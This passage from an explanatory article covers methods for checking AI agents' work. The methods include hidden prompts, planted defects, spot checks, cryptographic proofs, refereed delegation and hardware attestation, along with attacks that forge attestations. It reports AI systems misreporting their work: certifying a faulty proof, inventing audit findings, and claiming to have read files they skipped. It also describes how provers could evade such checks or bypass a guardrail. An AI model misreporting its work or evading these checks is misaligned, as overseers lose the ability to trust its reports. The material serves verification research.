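A match is very strong evidence that a reviewer used AI, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that they didn't. Most of the models the organisers had tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, and a reviewer could remove the instruction or reword the output. The method was also public for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases, so 795 is best read as a minimum. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the critic Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review alone. Shah, who led the ICML effort, calls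 them "viable and feasible". Both can be right, because hidden prompts are meant only to detect AI use, and Atito is worried about peer review more broadly.

The phrases don't show whether anyone examined the paper. If both appear in a review, the text of the PDF reached a language model, but the model may have analyzed the paper closely or not at all. Similarly, if a verifier hides "k7-4418" in file 140 and an agent reports it back, the agent's tools returned that line. The agent may have read the file, or it may have searched all 240 files for strings that look out of place.

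### Planted defects

To report a planted defect, such as a wrong step in a proof, a prover usually has to work through the material and notice the error. Planted defects therefore test whether the prover examined the material, whereas reporting a planted phrase only shows that it had access to it.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* shows how far apart the two can be.

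For this 2026 paper, the researchers took six defect-free files of evidence about computer networks and made four altered versions of each, with one visible defect per version. In some, a later observation contradicted an earlier one. Two AI verifiers, built on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every file three times and accepted all 24 altered versions each time, even though the defects were in the text they were given. Both models are small. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24, as expected, because the researchers had written its rules for exactly these defects.

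When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked for a sign-off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. In the same reports, it claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file.

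A planted defect can also fail because it is badly made, so Smyth and colleagues tested each one before running any agents. A model given only the relevant files had to report the defect, and it had to not report it after the researchers repaired the files. If the evidence was spread over several files, the model also had to not report the defect when any of those files was missing.

Choosing which defect to plant involves a trade-off, because an absurd phrase is easy to spot without following the argument, while a realistic defect will sometimes escape a reader who did follow it. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted typing errors, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. In runs with one to seven papers at a time, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 typing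 errors, which is a plausible pattern, although the numbers are small.

When Parekh and colleagues asked the model to audit 48 papers in batches of eight, it found 4 of 144 planted items. It also reported some that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers and supposed original wording. The papers were behind web links, so the model may never have retrieved them. Either way, a verifier can tell from the missed items that the audit is worthless. Because the model can invent findings, a verifier should look up each reported defect in the source, but shouldn't dismiss every unplanted one, since real papers also contain mistakes.

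### Three defects in 240 files

Suppose that a verifier plants three defects in a set of 240 proofs, as in OverclaimBench, and that an agent reads 87 of the files and reports that it read them all. The chance that all three defects lie in files it read is

(87/240) × (86/239) × (85/238) ≈ 0.047,

or about 5%. A verifier that insists on all three defects would therefore catch this agent at least 95% of the time.

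The calculation assumes that the verifier put each defect in a different file, chosen at random, and that a reader can recognise each one from that file alone. It also assumes that the agent had no hints about where the defects were. If the agent reads the most important files first and the verifier prefers to plant defects there, the agent does much better than 5%.

The example has so far left out completeness. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read all the evidence for a defect reported it 83.2% of the time. If that rate holds for each defect independently, an agent that reads all 240 files reports all three defects only 58% of the time, and the verifier would wrongly reject it the other 42% of the time. The real rejection rate is probably higher, because 83.2% is an average over five kinds of task and Smyth and colleagues found the proof defects harder to detect than most.

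The verifier can relax the rule or plant more defects. The table uses the same 83.2% and assumes that agents never report a defect they haven't read.

| Defects the agent must report | Agent that read 240 files passes | Agent that read 87 files passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 58% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 7 of 10 | 93% | 1% |

A test with ten defects that allows some misses is clearly better than one with three that allows none. Even a strict test with three defects reveals little about small gaps. If an agent skipped only 20 of the 240 files, there is a 77% chance that all three defects are in files it read.

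### Proofs of work

A verifier can also demand proof that the prover did computational work. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed this as a way to deter spam. The sender would have to compute a moderately hard function of the message, and the recipient could check the answer quickly. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly bother someone who sends ten emails a day but would be a serious burden for someone who sends ten million.

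In a common modern form, the verifier sends a nonce, and the prover must find a number that, when hashed with the nonce, gives an output starting with a set number of zero bits, for example 20. The only known method is to try one number after another, which takes about a million attempts on average. The verifier can check the result with a single hash.

This shows that someone probably computed about a million hashes after the nonce arrived, though a lucky prover may have needed fewer. It doesn't show that the prover did anything useful, because the puzzle has nothing to do with the task. An agent that skipped a code review can solve the puzzle in about a second and attach the solution to its report. Including the report in the hash doesn't help, since the puzzle is just as easy to solve for a false report as for a true one.

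Some older storage schemes have a similar gap. Ateniese and colleagues note that these schemes force a server to store at least as much data as the client's file, but not necessarily the file itself. Provable data possession closes this gap because the server's answer depends on the client's own blocks. In hash-tree sampling, the verifier likewise recomputes results of the actual task.

### Ways around a challenge

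A prover can relay the challenge to someone else. A storage company that has deleted a file could fetch the 460 blocks from a competitor that still has a copy, and its proof would be valid. A tight deadline limits this. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds can't have come from a server more than 300 km away, though it could have come from another company's server nearby. If the client pays for two copies, it can encrypt each with a different key so that the server can't use one copy to answer challenges for both. If the prover is an agent, the verifier can cut off its network access during the check.

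If a verifier repeats its questions, the system it checks can precompute the answers. For example, if a client always asks for the hash of the whole file, the server can store that hash and delete the file. The client can instead ask for the hash of a fresh nonce followed by the file, which the server can't compute without the data. But to check the answer, the client must either keep its own copy of the file or prepare a limited stock of nonces and answers in advance. With the tags of Ateniese and colleagues, the client needs neither and can issue as many random challenges as it likes.

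Planted items fail if the prover can recognise them. In the test by Parekh and colleagues, a single phrase, "dolphin choir", made up 37 of the 60 absurd insertions that they scored. An agent that noticed it once could have found the other 36 with a text search. A project's version history can also reveal a plant, as when yesterday's only change was to one line in a file that nobody had touched for years. The verifier should therefore vary its plants, model them on mistakes that people make, and insert them before the start of the history that the agent can see. It also has to keep them secret after the test. Smyth and colleagues share their files and list of defects only with researchers they have vetted, because future models could learn them in training if they were published.

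The verifier also needs a complete list of the flaws it planted so that it can remove the ones agents miss, since any left in a payments service after the test are real flaws.

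## How can a computation be checked without repeating it?

Spot checks repeat a small part of the work and often miss small gaps. For some computations, the prover can instead supply extra information that lets the verifier check the entire result with much less computation than it took to produce.

### Certificates

Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. The verifier could try one divisor after another, but if the prover also supplies the factors 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the claim. Computer scientists call such information a certificate. A computer can multiply the factors of a 600-digit number in a fraction of a second, even when finding them is infeasible.

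This certificate has a soundness error of 0, because no prime number is the product of two factors greater than 1. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover works, which makes certificates attractive for AI. As *Automation and Validation* (2025) points out, an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users could identify the other 10%. However, a certificate shows only that the result is right, not that the prover computed it, since the prover may have copied the factors.

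Often only one of the possible answers has a short certificate. An agent that claims to have found a bug can supply an input that crashes the program, and the verifier only has to run the program on that input. An agent that claims the program has no bugs would need a proof that covers every input, which is usually much harder to produce.

### Freivalds' test

A verifier can check some results without a certificate. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing time in a neural network.

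The prover claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are n × n matrices. The verifier picks a vector x of n random 0s and 1s, computes Bx, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is right, the two always agree.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover sends a C whose last entry is 51. The verifier can pick any of four vectors:

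| x | Bx | A(Bx) | Cx | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the whole second column of C by zero.

If C is not the product of A and B, comparing A(Bx) with Cx for a random 0/1 vector x catches the error with probability at least 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong, and fix every entry of x except the j-th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes row i of A(Bx) − Cx by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero for both values. After k independent rounds, the soundness error is at most (1/2)<sup>k</sup>.

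Each round takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method of computing AB. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds need 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion, and a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If the verifier draws the entries of x from a million different numbers instead of two, a single round gives about the same error probability.

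As with spot checks, the verifier must choose x after receiving C. A prover that knew the vector would be (1, 0) could fill the second column of C with anything. The test also assumes exact arithmetic, but neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round after each step, so A(Bx) and Cx can differ slightly even when the prover is honest.

Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics* applies similar checks to answers from AI-based solvers. One example is the determinant, a single number computed from a whole matrix. The solver first sends its answer, and the verifier then picks a random prime p and demands a proof that the answer is correct up to a multiple of p. The determinant of the matrix A above is −2. If a solver claims 5, the difference is 7, so every prime except 7 exposes the error, whether the solver lied or made a mistake.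 For a large matrix, the check takes little more time than reading the matrix.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions that a prover with a false claim can't answer reliably. The standard example uses graphs, networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming as a certificate, but nobody knows a general, easily checked certificate showing that they are not.

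The verifier can test that claim by secretly flipping a coin to choose one of the graphs. It renames that graph's points at random, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph was chosen. If the graphs differ in structure, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim survives 24 rounds with probability (1/2)<sup>24</sup>, or about one in 17 million.

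The protocol fails if the prover learns the coin flips. A transcript also convinces nobody else, because the verifier and the prover could have agreed on the flips beforehand.

Most current proofs for neural networks rely on another interactive proof, the sumcheck protocol. It lets a prover show that a very long sum has a certain value, and the verifier doesn't have to add up the terms. Take the formula g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3. Adding its values for every combination of x and y from 0 and 1 gives 3 + 3 + 5 + 6 = 17. The prover can prove this total in two rounds:

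1. The prover adds up the terms for y only and sends the formula that remains, 5x + 6. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 17, which they do (6 + 11). It then picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives 26.
2. The prover sends g with x set to 4, which is 4y + 11. The verifier checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 26 (11 + 15). It picks a random y, say 7, and gets 39.
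3. The verifier computes g(4, 7) itself and also gets 39, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 18. It would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 6x + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18. At x = 4 this formula gives 30 instead of 26, so the prover needs another false formula to support the 30. This continues until the verifier computes g itself and finds a mismatch. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a random number at which the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so this is very unlikely when the verifier picks from a huge range.

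With n variables, the sum has 2<sup>n</sup> terms. The prover must process all of them, but the verifier needs only n rounds and one evaluation of g. Each entry of a matrix product is also a sum, which is why the protocol suits neural networks.

### Succinct and zero-knowledge proofs

A succinct proof is much shorter than the computation and much faster to check. Designers usually make it non-interactive by deriving the challenges from hashes, so that the proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time. Because this again allows private retries, the soundness error has to be tiny. Solberg (2026) reports an error of 2<sup>−103</sup> for *Sable*, a proof system for language models. Part of this comes from a hash puzzle that takes about a billion attempts, which makes each retry require more computation.

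A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. For example, suppose a prover knows a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once, and wants to prove this without revealing the route. It renames the towns at random and commits separately to each entry of the renamed map, which records whether a road joins two towns. The verifier then makes one of two requests:

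- Open the whole map and reveal the renaming. This shows that the map is genuine but not where the route runs.
- Open only the roads on the route. This shows a round trip through every town, but not which towns they are.

A prover that doesn't know a route can prepare for either request but not both, so it passes each round with probability at most 1/2.

A provider proving that it ran a neural network correctly usually wants to hide the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic arrangement. The provider runs a model f with secret weights θ on the client's input x, then returns the output ŷ and a proof that f<sub>θ</sub>(x) = ŷ. The client learns nothing about θ. Similar proofs can show that a provider computed a test score on the declared data or followed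 a declared training procedure, without revealing the data.

To build such a proof, the prover first writes the computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the prover then shows that the equations hold. The prover commits to the weights and intermediate values, and uses sumcheck for the matrix multiplications. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, it shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of allowed pairs.

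### What proofs cost for neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, February 2025) estimated the overhead of a proof at no less than 10,000 times the computation itself. The overhead has since fallen a lot for inference, the use of a finished model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) presented FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a response. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an overhead of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, and Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. In the table below, tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

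| System | Computation | Time to prove | Overhead | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning (further training), 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 s | About 1,000 times | Yes |
| FlashProve | Next token after a 1,024-token text, 401 billion weights | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | 71–93 times | Yes |
| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s | 41–50 times | No |

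The overheads have different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with its own inference program, while the FlashProve figure uses a standard server with eight graphics processors (GPUs). FlashProve's model also uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Still, both overheads are roughly a hundredth of the 2025 estimate. Part of the gap may be because Arun and colleagues based their examples on older provers and a much smaller model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of those provers, zkLLM, and found that it still needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds.

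Xia and colleagues give several reasons why proving remains slow. AI chips are built to multiply 8- or 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, these values and other data total about 2.9 terabytes, so the prover has to work through the model layer by layer.

A verifier should also compare the time needed to check a proof with the time needed to run the computation again. Checking a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one processor core. By Solberg's figures, the GPU that made the proof could repeat the inference in about two seconds. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are public. A verifier with those weights and a good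 GPU is better off rerunning the inference. The proof helps an auditor who has no GPU, or a large number of people who all want to check the same result.

Zero-knowledge proofs are easier to justify, because a client can't rerun a model whose weights are secret. FlashProve's proofs are also smaller, at about 19 MB compared with 135 MiB for Sable. But by default a FlashProve proof covers only one token, while Sable proves every token of a reply and the rule that ended it.

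### Two provers and a referee

A client can avoid most of this overhead by giving the same computation to two provers. If their results differ, at least one is wrong, and a referee with little computing power can find out which.

This method, called refereed delegation, goes back to Canetti and colleagues. Suppose a program has a million steps. The provers agree on the starting state and disagree about the final one, so at some step they must begin with the same state and end with different ones. The referee asks both for a hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the provers diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. After about twenty questions, only one step is left. The referee obtains the state before that step, checks it against the hash both provers gave, and runs the step itself.

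The client gets the right result if at least one prover is honest, whereas a majority vote would need more than half of them to be honest. If every prover is dishonest, there is no such guarantee. Two provers that agree on a false result never cause a dispute, so the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues note that if the provers give different false results, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false answer. The client should therefore choose provers that have no common owner and no easy way to coordinate.

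Honest provers must also get bit-for-bit identical results. Floating-point arithmetic makes this difficult because the order of additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (1 + 10<sup>16</sup>) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, since the 1 is lost in rounding, while 1 + (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) gives 1. Different GPUs often add in different orders. Arun and colleagues, who adapted refereed delegation to running and training neural networks, wrote a library that fixes the order. It slowed a small Llama model by about 60%. They estimated that the whole procedure, including the duplicate run, takes less than ten times as much computation as a plain run.

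To check an AI agent's report that all tests pass, two independent servers could run the tests and a referee could settle any disagreement, as long as the tests always give the same result. This method doesn't work for a code review in prose, because two honest reviewers will write different reviews even if neither makes a mistake.

### Can AI agents produce such proofs?

A verifier that requires proofs will also reject agents that are right but can't prove it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called MERLIN-BENCH to measure how often this happens. In each of its 100 cases, the claim is true, and the agent has ten minutes and one attempt to convince a verifier program.

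In 36 cases the agent must find a certificate. Another 40 require an interactive proof, including sumcheck and graph non-isomorphism with 24 challenges. The last 24 use existing tools: Lean, which checks mathematical proofs; Dafny, which checks programs; and DRAT, a format for proofs that a logic problem has no solution. The soundness error of every interactive protocol is below 2<sup>−23</sup>, so an agent is very unlikely to pass by luck.

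GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 cases on average over three runs. It passed 25 of the 36 certificate cases, 21 of the 40 interactive proof cases and 16 of the 24 cases with existing tools. In single runs, Claude 5 Opus passed 59 cases and Kimi K3, the weakest model, passed 22.

Some failures were practical rather than mathematical. GPT-5.6 Terra made errors involving the protocol or its own tools and time in 45% of the interactive cases. When Shu and colleagues gave it purely practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving enough time to submit, it passed 14 of those cases instead of 9. When they told it how the problem was constructed and suggested a strategy, it passed 22. Agents also depend on writing and running code. On 18 of the certificate cases, Sol passed 12 with its tools and 2 without them.

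These results show that a verifier should treat a claim without a valid proof as unproved, not as false. They don't show that a verifier would reject 38% of true claims in practice, because Shu and colleagues kept a case only if at least one weaker model failed it and Sol could solve it when given the hidden structure and a reference solution. This selection made the cases harder than a random sample would be, but it also excluded any that Sol couldn't solve even with that help.

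### A valid proof of the wrong statement

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems deliver answers with proofs that a program can check, called proof-carrying output. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ. For inputs x and answer y, the proof must show that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning that the answer complies with the rule. Before acting on the answer, the user commits the question, rule, answer and proof to a ledger that nobody can edit, and reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

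They explicitly exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule. For example, if someone who earned €60,000 declares €40,000, the AI can still correctly prove how much tax is due on €40,000.

A specification can also be too weak. If a user asks for a sorting program but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list qualifies, and an agent could prove that it does. The user also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. The talk *Provably Safe AI* recommends "vericoding", in which a human writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. This prevents the AI from choosing an easy statement to prove, but the human can still forget a condition. Before relying on a proof, a verifier can look for the simplest program that would satisfy the specification,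 much as it would look for the easiest way to forge a test log.

Proofs of inference have the same problem. Sable and FlashProve both replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers and prove what that version computed. In Solberg's test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. On two standard benchmarks, Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals, so the whole-number versions may be good enough to serve. But if a provider serves the original and proves the whole-number version, the proof is about a model the customer didn't use. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider cut short, since the model still produced the shorter reply.

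Song objects that providers don't serve whole-number versions, so an honest provider might be unable to prove its own replies. FlashProve-Next instead commits to a record of the actual floating-point computation and checks random samples of it, allowing for rounding. This guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Song argues this is acceptable because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering the tolerated share from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and increases the overhead about 6.6 times.

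Nobody has formally defined what it means for an agent reviewing 240 files to examine each one carefully. A proof of inference could show at most that the model's input contained the text of every file and that the model then produced the report. Even that is some way off, because the longest text in Solberg's tests had 16,384 tokens, which would allow only about 68 tokens per file.

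## What does a signed statement from hardware prove?

Some processors can sign a statement about which program they have loaded, which takes much less computation than producing a proof of inference. Anyone can check the signature in milliseconds, but they have to trust the processor's maker and, in many cases, anyone with physical access to the machine.

### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read or change. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes its purpose as separating the cloud company that runs the chip, the manufacturer that secures it and the customer who controls the data. Intel's server processors offer SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer).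 AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

Remote attestation lets a TEE show a distant party which program it has loaded. Suppose a company wants to convince a client that its server runs a published test program:

1. The client sends a nonce.
2. The chip measures the program, which means that it hashes the code it loaded.
3. The chip signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a key that ordinary software on the machine can't read.
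4. The client checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, which links the key to a genuine chip.
5. The client compares the measurement with the expected value, for example a hash it computed from the published code.

Each part blocks an easy forgery. The nonce prevents the reuse of old statements. Without the certificate, the company could invent a key and sign anything. Without an expected value, the client would learn only that a genuine chip is running some program.

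The usual names for the roles come from *RFC 9334*, published by the IETF, the internet standards body. The server is the Attester, and its signed statement is Evidence. A Verifier appraises the Evidence and passes the result to the Relying Party, which decides whether to trust the server. The chip's manufacturer is an Endorser, and whoever supplies the expected hash is a Reference Value Provider. The client in the example is both Verifier and Relying Party. If it uses a cloud company's attestation service as the Verifier, it also has to trust that service.

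A matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't show what it does. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, Google publishes the start-up firmware of its protected virtual machines but not the source code. A client can confirm that a machine loaded Google's firmware, but would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out what it does.

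The measurement also covers only what the chip hashed, usually at start-up. If an attacker later takes over the program through a bug, the measurement stays the same. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites an attack through configuration tables that the host machine supplies at start-up. These tables can contain code, and because the measurement left them out, a malicious host could use them to run its own code inside the protected machine.

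### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs, actions and answers and blocks those that break its rules. Users of an online agent can't see whether the developer runs the guardrail it advertises. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, Jin, Duan and colleagues use attestation to show that the developer runs that guardrail.

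The developer first loads a public program that contains the guardrail, and the TEE measures it. The developer then adds the private agent, whose inputs, tool calls and outputs all pass through the public program. For a question x and a response r, the TEE signs the measurement together with

d = Hash(x, r).

The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the public program's measurement, and recomputes d. The developer doesn't have to reveal how the agent works.

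Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25–38% longer than without the enclave, and signing added about 0.1 seconds. The average overhead was 34%. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the enclave keeps all its software in memory, but still came to less than $5 a day.

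A valid attestation shows that the response came from a system running this exact guardrail program. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising it as proof of safety. One of the two guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and about two in five of its alarms were false. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also privately search for ways to fool it. The agent isn't measured, so if it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part of the agent to prompts, which can't execute anything.

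In this set-up, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, on a commercial service, so the attestation covered the program that requested a verdict but not the model that produced it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

The other gap was in their demonstration on the messaging app Telegram, where the signed data included the response but not the question. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent advises against it. A dishonest developer could ask the agent a harmless question, get a signed "Yes, that is a sensible plan", and present it as the answer about the savings. The full design prevents this by including the question in the hash. If the user adds a random string to the question, that string serves as a nonce, which the design otherwise lacks.

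All of this depends on Amazon, whose software isolates the enclave and whose key is at the root of the signature. That may be fine for a user who already trusts Amazon.

### Forgery with access to the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to an Intel server could steal its signing key. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot to observe the data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the first attack, WireTap, needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to newer servers for a similar price.

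These servers encrypt the data in memory, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret. Intel's earlier PC chips had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server chips protect up to 1 TB.

Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one fully updated Intel machine to sign any statement on any computer. The other checks don't help against a forger with such a key, who can copy the expected measurement from the published code and include whatever nonce the verifier sends. The soundness error for that prover is 1 until someone revokes the key. The researchers also ran AI workloads with no protection while passing off a genuine attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own.

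On AMD's chips, TEE.fail recovered keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs attestations. That breaks the secrecy of the program's data without directly letting an attacker forge attestations.

AMD and Intel both consider physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change the company's earlier position. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption of existing chips. In a separate notice, Intel (2025) recommends an integrity mode on some newer chips, but only against attacks that redirect memory accesses, such as Battering RAM, another physical attack from 2025. That recommendation does not cover WireTap and TEE.fail, which only read memory traffic.

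This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank mainly fears hackers and the cloud company guards the building. It is not reasonable when the prover owns the server, because the party with physical access then also has a reason to forge.

### Forgery by software alone

Attacks published in 2026 don't require opening the machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) manipulated how data travel between the parts of an AMD processor, so that its security processor set up memory protection incorrectly. They could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD released firmware updates, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum versions that verifiers should require.

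A version number would be useless if old, flawed firmware could sign reports with a newer one. AMD prevents this with a chain of hashes. In simplified form, each chip has a secret root seed K<sub>255</sub>, and

K<sub>i−1</sub> = Hash(K<sub>i</sub>).

Firmware version 20 receives K<sub>20</sub>, from which it can compute K<sub>19</sub> but not K<sub>21</sub>, because nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards. Each version's signing key depends on its K value, so an attacker who takes over version 20 can't sign as version 21.

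Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan) processor. The attacker needs control of the server's software and firmware storage, but not physical access. With the root seed, the attacker can compute the key for every version, so requiring a recent version no longer protects a verifier.

AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had disclosed in 2021. But that flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and the hash chain was supposed to keep flaws in old firmware from affecting newer versions. A verifier that receives a report from a Milan server can't tell whether the owner has extracted the seed.

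| Attack | Access needed | Processors | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores | Out of scope |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Software | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Firmware updates |
| Root seed extraction, May 2026 | Software | AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan) | No action |

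### Controlling where the machine is

The most common defense against the physical attacks is to accept attestations only from machines in well-guarded buildings. But ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. The Ritual employee points out in the essay that anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own Intel server, and the attestation will look like one from Google's data center. At the time of writing, Google was reportedly working on a way to tell the two apart.

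*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation that holds the machines sign a certificate for each chip's unique identifier. The verifier does the ordinary attestation, then compares the chip's identifier with the certificate, which adds about 5 milliseconds. A key extracted from the attacker's own machine doesn't help, because the manufacturer's certificate links that key to a chip the organisation never certified. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips.

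Other schemes rely on more than the owner's signature. The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to confirm where machines are and records the results in a shared registry. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a related method that links the TEE to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that the cloud company certifies. This adds another component that can fail. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a 2026 flaw in widely shared TPM code that could let someone with administrator rights on the machine falsify attestation keys.

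Sakurai doesn't expect a hardware fix soon, so controlling the location is probably the best available protection against physical attacks. That protection still depends on the organisation's guards and employees, and TEE.fail takes only about 15 minutes at the machine. Guards also don't stop attacks that need only software. If an AI company certifies its own servers, the certificate shows that the company has physical access to them, which is what a sceptical verifier worries about. States that distrust each other's chips as well as each other's data centers gain even less.

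### Several manufacturers and operators

A verifier can also require the same result from machines by different manufacturers. If a prover had an independent 10% chance of forging an attestation from each of two chips, it could forge both 1% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because TEE.fail used much the same equipment on Intel and AMD machines, and someone who owns both servers has access to both.

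Using machines that belong to different operators helps more. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result, as in refereed delegation, provided honest machines always get the same result. But each additional operator makes secrets such as a model's weights less safe, because a thief needs to break into only one operator to steal them.

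### Revoking stolen keys

Once a manufacturer knows that someone has stolen a key, it can add the key's certificate to a list that verifiers consult. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key and asked verifiers to download a list updated after 9 November 2025. The sample verification tool that came with the bot contained an older copy of the list, so it still accepted the fake attestations.

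A verifier therefore has to refresh the list regularly and reject attestations when it can't. Even then, revocation works only if someone discovers the theft. Intel knew about this key because the researchers used it openly, but a forger who signs one false statement a month may never attract attention. Sakurai's scheme lets the machine's owner withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer, which shortens the delay but doesn't reveal hidden thefts.

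### Evidence from timing

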